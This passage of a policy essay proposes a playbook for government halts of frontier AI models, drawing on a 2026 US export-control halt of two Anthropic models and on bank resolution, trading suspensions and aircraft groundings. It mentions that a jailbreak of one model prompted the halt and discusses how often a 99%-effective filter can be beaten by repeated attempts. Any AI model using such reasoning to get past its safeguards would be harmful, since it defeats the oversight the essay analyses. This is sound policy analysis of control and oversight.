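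The memorandum also conflicts in practice with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to stop their models at any time. For national security systems, the memorandum demands nearly the reverse. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* sums up its central demand as no "kill switches". A developer could probably satisfy both by running the government's copies on separate machines, with a switch that works only after a federal official approves. A playbook should list those copies and require each order to state whether it includes them. Otherwise, a developer in a hurry might cut off a military system, or leave a dangerous copy running because it was afraid to shut it down.

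### How a bank's living will works

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the June restrictions showed the danger of relying too heavily on a few American providers, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). Carney, who from 2011 to 2018 chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that sets standards for dealing with failing banks, also compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis.

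Regulators call the orderly handling of a failed bank "resolution", and a resolution plan, or living will, is the bank's advance plan for it. The United States has two sets of rules, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, large banking groups plan for their own bankruptcy. A separate rule of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, requires plans from large insured banks themselves. The process runs roughly as follows:

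1. **Mapping.** The bank lists the functions that its customers and the wider economy can't do without, such as payments. It then traces which subsidiary, staff, software and suppliers each one needs.

2. **Filing.** The biggest American banks file every two years and others every three under the current FDIC rule, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions*.

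3. **Review.** The FDIC and the Federal Reserve jointly review the Dodd-Frank plans. If they find a "deficiency", a weakness that could make the plan unworkable, the bank normally has 90 days to submit a better one. If it fails, they can demand more capital or restrict its growth, and after two more years they can make it sell parts of its business. In December 2016 they barred Wells Fargo from setting up foreign banking units or buying non-bank companies because it had not repaired its plan. They lifted the ban the following April.

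4. **Closing.** The authority that licensed the bank closes it, ideally on a Friday evening, and appoints the FDIC to take over. The FDIC tries to sell it before Monday. If no buyer is ready, it can move the business into a bridge bank, a temporary bank under its control, for up to two years, with three possible extensions of a year each.

5. **The short stay.** Many financial contracts let the other party quit when a bank fails, and a rush to do so can destroy whatever value is left. US law suspends that right for derivatives and similar contracts until 5 pm on the next business day, so after a Friday closing the FDIC has until Monday afternoon to transfer them. EU law allows a stay until midnight at the end of the next business day, and Swiss law allows two working days.

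6. **Crisis groups.** For each globally important bank, regulators from its home country and its main host countries meet in a crisis management group. They share information and review the plan, but each country keeps its own legal powers.

The plans now pass these reviews easily. FDIC's *Agencies Publish Resolution Plan Feedback Letters* (2026) reports no deficiencies or lesser shortcomings in the 2025 plans of eight American and 56 foreign banks. Four American banks had also corrected earlier weaknesses in their planning for derivatives. ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026) reports that Jonathan Gould, the Comptroller of the Currency and a member of the FDIC's board, doubts that the exercise adds much and complains that regulators have turned informal feedback into binding requirements without notice or comment. His complaint about informal feedback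 would apply equally to an AI playbook if officials kept adding demands in private letters. The clean results may mean that banks have improved their plans, or that reviewing documents can't reveal what would go wrong when the plans are used.

### March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank announced on Wednesday 8 March that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on Friday. California's regulator closed it on Friday morning because it could not last until the evening.

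The bank had filed its first plan under the FDIC's rule only three months earlier. The FDIC had no buyer ready that weekend. On Sunday the government promised to protect every deposit, including those above the insurance limit, and on Monday the FDIC opened a bridge bank. Two weeks later it agreed to sell the bridge bank to First Citizens.

The FDIC suspended plan filings for a time during the first Trump administration, according to Freshfields, then tightened its rule in 2024 after the bank failures of 2023. It has since begun to loosen the rule. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC seeks to ease large bank resolution planning requirements* (2026) describes a June proposal to ask for less information and exempt more of the smaller filers, and KPMG's *Resolution submissions FDIC proposal* adds that the agency has waived the filings due in October 2026 and 2027. Preparation for rare emergencies seems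 to lose support when nothing has gone wrong for a while, and an AI playbook would face the same problem.

In a 2025 speech, Travis Hill, who now chairs the FDIC, said that the main goal of resolution planning should be to make a weekend sale of a failed bank as likely as possible, with a briefly operated bridge bank as the second choice. He wants plans to contain less narrative and more of the operational information FDIC staff would need, according to Orrick's *FDIC’s Hill previews bank resolution-planning, assessment changes* (2026). That seems right for AI plans too, because officials would need current phone numbers for critical customers more than a long description of how to stop a model.

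Switzerland had more time and a better plan, but chose not to use the plan. Swiss authorities had worked with foreign regulators in Credit Suisse's crisis group to prepare a resolution in which shareholders would lose everything and bondholders would become the bank's new owners. On Sunday 19 March the government instead used emergency law to support a takeover by UBS, the country's other giant bank, for 3 billion francs. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said afterwards that following the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage.

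The FSB reviewed the case that October. It found that the prepared resolution had been a workable alternative and that the crisis group had helped the authorities get ready. It defended the international framework but identified several problems, including the need for enough public funding to keep a bank liquid during resolution and legal obstacles to converting bonds held in other countries. It also wanted authorities to prepare more than one way of handling a failure. In line with this, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, asked in 2024 for more options in the planning for UBS.

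In California, events moved too fast for the plan, and in Switzerland, ministers judged the plan too risky to try. An AI playbook could fail in either way. Only about a day passed between Amazon's warning to the White House and the June order, which was too little time to compile a list of critical users. If the playbook's only option is a full shutdown that would disrupt hospitals, officials may well set it aside and improvise, which is another reason to prepare graduated measures.

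### A register of critical uses

Nobody seems to have published a detailed living will for AI developers. The closest published work, *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), approaches the problem from the customer's side. It argues that rules on trustworthy AI cover whether a system is safe and fair but not what happens when it disappears. British financial rules do cover the loss of a technology, whether or not it is AI. A firm must identify its important services, map what each depends on, and set an "impact tolerance", the longest or worst disruption it could accept. It must then show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. Shelby proposes sorting AI uses by how critical they are and how easily the firm could replace the model.

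A playbook could apply the same method to frontier models. The entries below are invented.

| Use | Longest acceptable interruption | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital sorts urgent referrals | 1 hour | Staff sort by hand, then an older model that the hospital has tested |
| A bank screens payments for fraud | 4 hours | A simpler program, with more manual checks |
| A water company looks for flaws in its control software | 3 days | Another developer's model |
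| A publisher drafts marketing copy | 2 weeks | Nothing |

Customers would have to supply most of this information, because a developer sees accounts and requests but often can't tell what a service is for. They could register voluntarily in return for early warning of a halt. A cloud reseller or software company would register on behalf of the hospitals that use the model through its account. The register would need good protection, since it would show an attacker which institutions depend on a single supplier.

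Each entry should also record the exact model version and who can change it. If a hospital's software automatically moves to a new release, an entry naming the old one no longer identifies the model in use.

### A fallback that somebody has tested

*Towards a Responsible AI Development Lifecycle* (2022) had already urged organisations to decide what they would do if they had to withdraw an AI system. Judges who lose a sentencing tool can simply go back to working without it, but a hospital that has reassigned the staff who used to sort referrals may no longer be able to sort them by hand.

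Another model is the obvious substitute, but it can fail without anyone noticing. Shelby calls this silent degradation, where the service keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. Suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 referral letters a day, and its usual model misfiles 1% of them while an untested substitute misfiles 4%. Over an eighteen-day halt, the hospital would misfile 540 more letters than usual. If it had run both models on 500 old letters beforehand, it would have seen roughly 5 errors from the usual model and 20 from the substitute, and could have planned extra checks.

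A substitute model's safeguards also have to allow the tasks it is needed for. According to the senators' letter, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because the safeguards on American models interfered with the work. A security team should therefore test its fallback model on the tasks the team would face in an emergency, including ones that look like an attack.

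The developer's own older model is usually the easiest replacement, and halting the new one frees machines to run it. But this doesn't work if the order covers all the developer's models or if the older one has the same flaw. A rival's model avoids those problems, but the rival may not have enough machines to serve many new customers at once. Critical users should probably arrange for both, and rivals could agree in advance to serve hospitals and utilities first.

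### Exemptions and advance word

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider the risk that a full shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez cites this requirement in his survey of stopping rules. It is a useful precedent, but it would not have guaranteed that a hospital kept its service. A playbook could go further and exempt the organisations on its approved list by name.

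Whether an exemption from a halt order is safe depends on the danger. If strangers are misusing a model through a faulty filter, a vetted hospital or a team of defenders can usually keep using it. If the model itself is attacking other systems, officials may have to cut off exempt users too. Exempt users therefore need a fallback, and they should lose the exemption if they never test it.

The list should include foreign defenders. When Mythos 5 was first partially restored in June, access went to American institutions. Britain made its request after the order, when Washington had little reason to reconsider. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another rather than rely on commercial contracts. G7 leaders discussed a scheme for "trusted partners" in June. Progress since then looks uneven. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK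 pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the EU's cybersecurity agency still had no access to that model.

A group modelled on the banks' crisis groups could bring the United States together with the governments whose hospitals and utilities rely most on American models. Members would agree on which users to exempt, keep a shared list of critical services, and be told of an order before it takes effect if secrecy allows. The United States would still make the final decision. Switzerland also chose its own solution for Credit Suisse, even though the bank had a crisis group, but foreign regulators at least knew the bank and the options.

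### Annual drills

Once a year, the developer could switch off a model for a few volunteer customers and see whether their substitutes work. It might start with an hour on a quiet morning and later try a whole day without telling staff the exact time. Customers would record how long the change took, what broke, and how far quality fell. Officials would send a practice order, so the exercise also tests the contact lines.

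Drills cost money, and a company will be tempted to rehearse only what it knows it can do. The FDIC has proposed an incentive for banks that might also work for AI developers. According to Orrick, large banks could pay lower insurance fees if they show they can quickly fill a virtual data room, the secure site where possible buyers examine a failing bank. Similarly, if a developer proves in a drill that it can block a dangerous function while protecting critical users, officials could promise to try that narrow block first, unless the danger is immediate.

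### Where the bank comparison breaks down

A bank enters resolution because it has failed or is about to, but a developer may be profitable and well run when the government halts its model, as Anthropic was in June. The developer therefore has much more to lose and a better case for getting its product back. Officials also have no reason to replace its managers, wipe out its shareholders or sell the company, and they need its engineers to repair the model.

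When a bank fails, its valuable services can usually continue under a new owner the following Monday. Moving a dangerous model to another company would not remove the danger, so customers need a different model, which may do the job less well. The short stay on ending contracts doesn't carry over directly either. It keeps a bank's contracts in force until someone takes them over, but customers of a halted model should leave quickly if they have something better. A narrower stay might still help by preventing lenders from treating a halt of a few days as a default by the developer.

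Banks also pay into a fund that protects depositors. Nothing similar exists for a clinic that has to hire temporary staff because a model is offline, or for a developer that loses sales over a mistaken order. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that developers might need outside support to shut down a dangerous model, partly because they fear falling behind less careful rivals. A small levy on frontier developers could pay for emergency access to substitute models for hospitals and utilities. Using the levy to compensate the developer would be harder to justify, unless a later review found that officials had no good grounds for the order.

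## When and how a halt ends

Customers can plan around an outage more easily if they know what would end it, but on 12 June neither Anthropic nor its customers knew. No published account of Lutnick's letter mentions an expiry date or a fix that would satisfy him, and the government and Anthropic worked out the conditions for ending the order while it was in force.

### From the first talks to the return

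On Saturday 13 June Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. "The ball is in Anthropic's court," he added, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

The two sides met at the Commerce Department that Monday. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that Anthropic flew in Logan Graham, who ran its frontier red team, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini to talk with CAISI researchers and staff from Cairncross's office. Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. Anthropic repeated that officials were overstating the danger, and the controls were still in place at the end of the day. WIRED's source said Fable 5's return would probably depend on Anthropic fully resolving the jailbreak concerns.

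If officials meant "fully" literally, Fable 5 could never have come back. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, says that a model nobody can jailbreak is unattainable in practice.

Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, took a leading part in the talks, while Amodei stayed in the background. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that this helped reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, but it was unclear which steps that required.

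On Friday 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The partners were more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), which first reported the letter. Fable 5 stayed restricted, but Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the institutions listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

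Mythos 5 therefore returned first, although it had fewer safeguards and Amazon had jailbroken Fable 5. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who could use the underlying abilities, since they could vet a hundred institutions but not the general public.

Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that by the next day several agencies had decided Fable 5 could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree. Kessler, the Commerce under secretary, told a House committee in July that the June letter imposing the halt had needed no review by other departments, S&P Global (2026) reports. Commerce could therefore start the halt alone, but at least two other agencies could apparently prolong it. A playbook could require any agency that wants to extend a halt to give written reasons by a fixed time, and treat silence as consent to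 ending it.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export control, diversion means a controlled item reaching someone who shouldn't have it. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

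Mythos 5 took longer to return. Nobody needed a licence for it any more, but Anthropic had restored it only to the approved US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over other partners, presumably including the EU. Chatham House notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order blocked that access within days. A halt can evidently end in law while some of its limits continue by informal agreement, so the document that ends an order should list any limits that remain.

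### The new safeguard

Anthropic fixed the problem with a filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more false alarms. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

A safeguard that blocks 99% of attempts may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and dozens of blocked requests from one account should attract attention. Still, a test for ending a halt should measure how much work it takes to get a useful answer as well as the share of requests blocked.

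The test also needs enough attempts to show that a technique rarely works. If about 300 attempts all fail, testers can be roughly 95% confident that the technique works less than 1% of the time. They should include variations that the developer hasn't seen, since a filter trained on one report may catch little beyond that report's wording. The test must also limit false alarms, because otherwise a filter could pass by blocking every question about code.

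According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers rated the old safeguards highly in their tests too. That supports releasing Fable 5, but it makes the new filter a less convincing explanation for the government's change of mind. If the old safeguards were already that good, either the halt was unnecessary or officials were worried about something that safeguards alone couldn't settle. Kessler told the committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments. Anthropic paraphrases CAISI's findings in one line and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how they affected the decision to impose the halt or the decision to end it.

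A developer may also want to loosen a safeguard after a halt ends. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Those safeguards were unrelated to the June order, but the company has promised to reduce the new cyber filter's false alarms too. A playbook could allow a looser version of a safeguard whenever it passes the test that ended the halt.

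### Criteria and negotiated terms

Reversal criteria help a developer only if it knows them early enough to work towards them. In June, most of the conditions emerged from the talks or appeared in the letters that ended the restrictions.

According to a Reuters account of the 30 June letter, relayed by Sobhan, Anthropic promised to look for and deal with security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) describes these commitments as the basis for lifting the controls. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

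| Condition | When it became public | Could a test settle it? | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the jailbreak | 13 June | Yes, but nobody published a pass mark | A criterion, announced a day late |
| Deal with the government's security concerns | 27 June, in reports of the talks | No | A promise that officials could interpret as they liked |
| "Appropriate safeguards" for trusted partners | 26 June | Only with a definition of "appropriate" | A finding, announced once officials had made it |
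| Acceptable diversion risk | 30 June, as a reason for release | Perhaps, with a published method | The legal ground for the order, with no threshold |
| Three undertakings | 26 and 30 June | No, they concern future conduct | Negotiated terms |

The entry on diversion risk is the most favorable to the government. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the two legal grounds in the original letter was an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Anthropic could have inferred from this that the order would end when the risk became acceptable, but not how good a filter had to be for the order to end.

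The undertakings are reasonable, and officials can more easily accept an imperfect filter from a company that reports problems. But protocols for future models have no bearing on whether Fable 5 was safe on 30 June. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its best product was offline, so it could not easily refuse them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce" and describes the continuing risk of another shutdown as a threat to the share sale. A playbook could let a developer offer such undertakings in return for an earlier release, but officials shouldn't be able to demand them once the model has passed the agreed test.

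Reimposing a halt should also require the same evidence as imposing it the first time. If officials could reimpose one whenever "circumstances change", they could do so for almost any reason, including an unrelated dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, wrote that officials were apparently inventing opaque rules as they went, and that lifting the controls could not undo the damage to customers' confidence in American models.

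### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof depends on how an order ends.

A halt order with an end date lapses unless an official renews it. The government therefore has to show why the halt should continue, and the developer doesn't have to do anything for it to end.

If a halt is to end because the model has been fixed, the developer should have to show that the repair works, since it built the repair and holds the records. The government should publish the pass mark and finish its own tests by a deadline, because a shortage of testers could otherwise keep a repaired model offline for weeks. If officials miss the deadline, the developer could use results from an outside laboratory that both sides approved in advance.

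In a staged return, the model goes first to testers, then to vetted organisations, then to a small share of the public and finally to everyone. The developer makes the case for starting, but once a stage has run for its agreed time without serious trouble, the government has to show why the next one shouldn't begin. Lutnick's letter of 26 June created one stage and gave no date for another. Without dates, being on a list of trusted partners can become a lasting privilege.

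**Appeal.** A company that goes to court must normally show that the order was unlawful or unreasonable, and the court may never rule on the question. Legion Legaltech dropped its suit after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed a company's appeal over export licences as moot after the State Department stopped automatically refusing its applications. Officials can therefore sometimes avoid an unwelcome ruling by lifting the order. Eighteen days is also much shorter than the 60 days that the AI Kill Switch Act would give a company just to file its case.

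**Mistaken evidence.** If the evidence for an order turns out to be wrong, the halt should end immediately and without conditions, because there is nothing to repair. The developer will usually find the mistake, as Anthropic believed it had when weaker models reproduced Amazon's results. The government should then have a day or two to either rebut the new evidence or withdraw the order. Lutnick referred in his post to the risks "now" presented, which suggests they had fallen but doesn't show whether the original finding was right. A clear answer would help officials judge the next warning from the same source.

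### How long other halts last

India has shut down internet service more often than any other country, so its shutdown rules have been used many times. The *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017*, from the Department of Telecommunications, set no maximum length for a shutdown. A review committee had to meet within five working days and record whether an order was lawful, but the rules gave it no express power to cancel one.

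In August 2019 the government cut off internet access in Jammu and Kashmir. India's Supreme Court ruled on the shutdown the following January in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (Ramana, 2020). The court held that the rules did not permit indefinite suspensions, and required reviews at least every seven working days. But the court did not strike down the restrictions in Kashmir, as The Wire, an Indian news site, pointed out. Some restrictions lasted until February 2021, more than a year after the judgment and 550 days after they began, according to Law and Other Things' *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*.

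India's government limited suspension orders to 15 days in November 2020, and its Department of Telecommunications kept the limit in the *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*. Officials must now publish each order with its reasons, and the committee must meet within five days and may set the order aside. If a less senior official signs an order in an emergency, it lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. However, the committee's members are all senior civil servants of the government that issued the order, and the rules don't prevent officials from issuing a new 15-day order when the old one runs out.

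There is little evidence on whether the reviews take place. A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that neither the home ministry nor the telecoms department kept records of state-ordered shutdowns, so nobody could tell from central records how often reviewers had met or disagreed with an order. An AI playbook should require officials to publish the date and result of every review.

American securities law is stricter about repeated orders. Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspend trading in a company's shares for up to 10 business days without a hearing. In the 1970s the SEC issued one ten-day order after another against Canadian Javelin, keeping its shares suspended for more than a year. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC could not keep extending a suspension on the same facts. The suspension had already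 ended, but the court decided the case anyway because short orders might otherwise always expire before a court could review them. Someone challenging an AI halt after it has ended could try the same argument.

When an SEC suspension expires, shares listed on an exchange can trade again immediately. For shares traded elsewhere, a broker generally has to review current information about the company and file a form with FINRA, the brokers' own regulator, before it can quote a price. This check protects investors from a company that can't produce reliable information, without extending the suspension.

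The FAA's March 2019 order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX had no end date. The agency published the repairs it proposed to require in August 2020, took public comments for 45 days, and lifted the grounding that November, 20 months after imposing it. Airlines had to install new flight-control software, reroute some wiring, and test the sensors whose false readings had contributed to both crashes. They also had to fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service, and pilots needed new training. The conditions were public, and an airline could meet them one aircraft at a time.

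Publishing conditions needn't take that long. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft on 6 January 2024. On 24 January it approved detailed inspection instructions, and each aircraft that passed could fly again. That took 18 days, as long as the time between Lutnick's first and last letters. Checking bolts is easier than agreeing on how much a model helps a hacker, but even a rough checklist would have helped Anthropic.

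### Automatic expiry or no end date

Officials have little personal reason to end a halt because they risk more blame for releasing a model than for keeping it offline. An expiry date counteracts this by requiring someone to decide again and sign the decision. With a 14-day limit, the June order would have expired on 26 June. Lutnick lifted the halt on Mythos 5 that day anyway, but the limit would also have required him to justify keeping Fable 5 offline.

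A halt order with a fixed end date may expire before the fault is fixed. A developer could stall until the deadline, and an attacker who knows the date can wait for it. Renewals also become routine when a repair is slow. Under a 15-day limit, keeping the 737 MAX grounded would have required about 41 consecutive orders, and the later ones would probably have received little scrutiny.

A narrower measure could instead replace the halt when it expires. In the earlier invented example, a serious flaw does $200 million of harm a day and a full halt costs $30 million a day in lost use. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the flaw is still serious when the order runs out. Releasing the model without restrictions then has an expected cost of $60 million a day. A narrower block that prevents 80% of the harm and costs $2 million a day in lost use reduces this to $14 million, less than half the cost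 of continuing the halt. If the block prevents only half the harm, the expected cost is $32 million a day, and renewing the halt would be slightly better.

The limits could also get longer as the evidence improves. A first order might last three days. Officials could renew it for up to 14 days if testers had reproduced the flaw. Any extension beyond that would need approval from someone outside the department that issued the order, after hearing from the developer. Unlike the SEC, officials should be able to renew an order on the same facts, because an unrepaired flaw is a good reason to continue it, but only if the developer has had a chance to dispute those facts.

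Export law already has a control that expires. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish its technical thresholds for AI models in 0Y521, a holding category for newly controlled items. Entries normally lapse after a year unless Commerce extends them or moves them to a permanent category. A year is far too long for an emergency halt, but a published entry would at least apply the same threshold to every developer.

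An order without an end date is easiest to defend when testers have confirmed the fault and the developer has a published test to pass, as Boeing eventually did. In June, officials thought the NSA had confirmed the jailbreak, but Anthropic had no published test to pass. A short order that lapsed unless renewed would therefore have suited the case better.

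## What would bind the two sides

A playbook's expiry date, notice window or test for ending a halt protects a developer only if officials have to respect it. The playbook's legal form largely determines whether they have to. In the United States, officials and developers have so far relied on the weaker forms.

### Three forms, and an executive order

A playbook could be an informal understanding between officials and executives, a signed agreement, or a statute with rules made under it. A president can also issue an executive order, which instructs agencies without a vote in Congress.

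| Form | Who can enforce it | Can the public read it? | After a change of government | During a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal understanding | Nobody | Rarely | Lasts only if the new officials want it | Likely to collapse |
| Signed agreement | A court, if it is a real contract | Only if the parties publish it | Continues until it expires or one side ends it | Either side may walk away and argue about damages |
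| Executive order | The president, over the agencies | Usually | The next president can cancel it with a signature | The president can waive it |
| Statute and rules | Courts, against officials and developers | Yes | Stays until Congress repeals it, though agencies can rewrite the rules | Officials still have to make the findings it requires |

The two sides can reach an informal understanding in a week and change it as models change. But it depends on the people who made it, and a new commerce secretary may never have heard of it.

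A signed agreement would bind the government only weakly. A developer that successfully sued for breach of contract would normally get money rather than its model back. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable to savings banks after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised them, but the new rules stayed in force. Courts are also reluctant to read a contract as giving up a public power unless it does so unmistakably. Even if Commerce had signed a promise of 24 hours' notice, it could probably still order an immediate halt and argue about compensation later.

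Statutes are slow to pass and correct, but they bind officials more firmly. Since *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), courts have generally required agencies to follow their own binding regulations until they properly change them. A new statute would also have to address existing powers such as export controls, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not change. Congress could make the statute's procedure the only legal way to order a halt, or require the same protections whichever power is used.

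An executive order on AI can be short-lived. Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

### The June executive order and the unpublished framework

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order Trump signed on 2 June, deals with models before their release. The director of the NSA uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and may choose those partners with officials. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

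The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what happens if the 30 days run out while the government is still testing, or while the two sides disagree about a repair. The order does not cover either case. Because the process is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway and risk the government's anger.

The order contains no procedure for halting a model that people already use. Under one clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the action against Anthropic ten days later a "stark contradiction" of that clause. The action was hard to reconcile with the clause's spirit but probably did not breach its wording, which limits only what that section authorises. Another clause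 preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so Anthropic could not have relied on it in court.

Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials went through a draft on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. The officials did not plan to publish it, and according to The Information they were still refusing to release information about it in early November. The framework may include a procedure for halts, but outsiders can't check. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A cloud company or hospital that hasn't seen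 the framework also can't prepare for anything in it.

### Anthropic's pledges and OpenAI's delayed launch

On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic publicly pledged to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work with rivals on a shared voluntary standard. The jailbreak pledge comes closest to addressing a halt, because Anthropic will also let officials test the safeguards it builds in response. But it does not commit Anthropic to pausing a model on request. Officials did not promise anything in return, such as notice before the next order.

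OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 is the best example of an informal understanding. In late June, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the launch to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first such request to an American developer before a release. OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. The government had approved them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), though OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The law firm Steptoe noted that the list was not public and nobody could apply to join it.

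Officials cleared a broad release on 8 July and OpenAI went ahead the next day. The delay lasted 13 days, well under the 30 in the executive order, and no customer lost a model they were using. The informal route was fairly quick for a launch, but it set no precedent for a halt, because officials published neither a test the model had to pass nor a finding that it had passed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", but the company had no order to appeal.

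### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an independent auditor or evaluator, and has a committee of independent directors oversee the whole arrangement.

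None of the four layers covers stopping a model at the government's request. The companies must see that problems are "remediated", which could mean withdrawing a model, but they decide whether to do that. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amazon and Microsoft have not signed it, although they host other developers' models and would have to help carry out a halt.

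Five of the six companies had already made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration in 2023. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists outside testing and sharing information about risks among them. Three years later a new administration was negotiating similar promises again, so such commitments evidently don't carry over well from one administration to the next.

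The accord had no dates until December. After meeting the administration's AI task force, the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and publish a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that the commitments remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could include a tested way of stopping its models among the controls, but the published commitments don't require it.

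The task force may yet produce something closer to a playbook. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its leaders, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches and jailbreaks. That system could become an escalation channel. The leaders also told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The accord gives them no penalty to impose, but developers may suspect that the government would respond as it did in June.

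An agency also needs enough staff to keep the promises it signs. CISA would be a natural office for transmitting orders, but the Brennan Center found that it had lost a third of its staff under Trump by June and had no Senate-confirmed leader.

### The dispute over licensing without a law

Anthropic wants Congress to give the government a power to block unsafe deployments. After its models returned, it asked for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers through a durable and transparent process. A company can prepare for a rule it has read, and a rule that also covers its rivals removes the commercial reward for being less careful. Anthropic would also benefit because its rivals would have to take on burdens it has already accepted. OpenAI objected to the government's access process becoming "the long-term default". Axios reported in June that both companies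 were pressing the administration to write a review process into formal rules.

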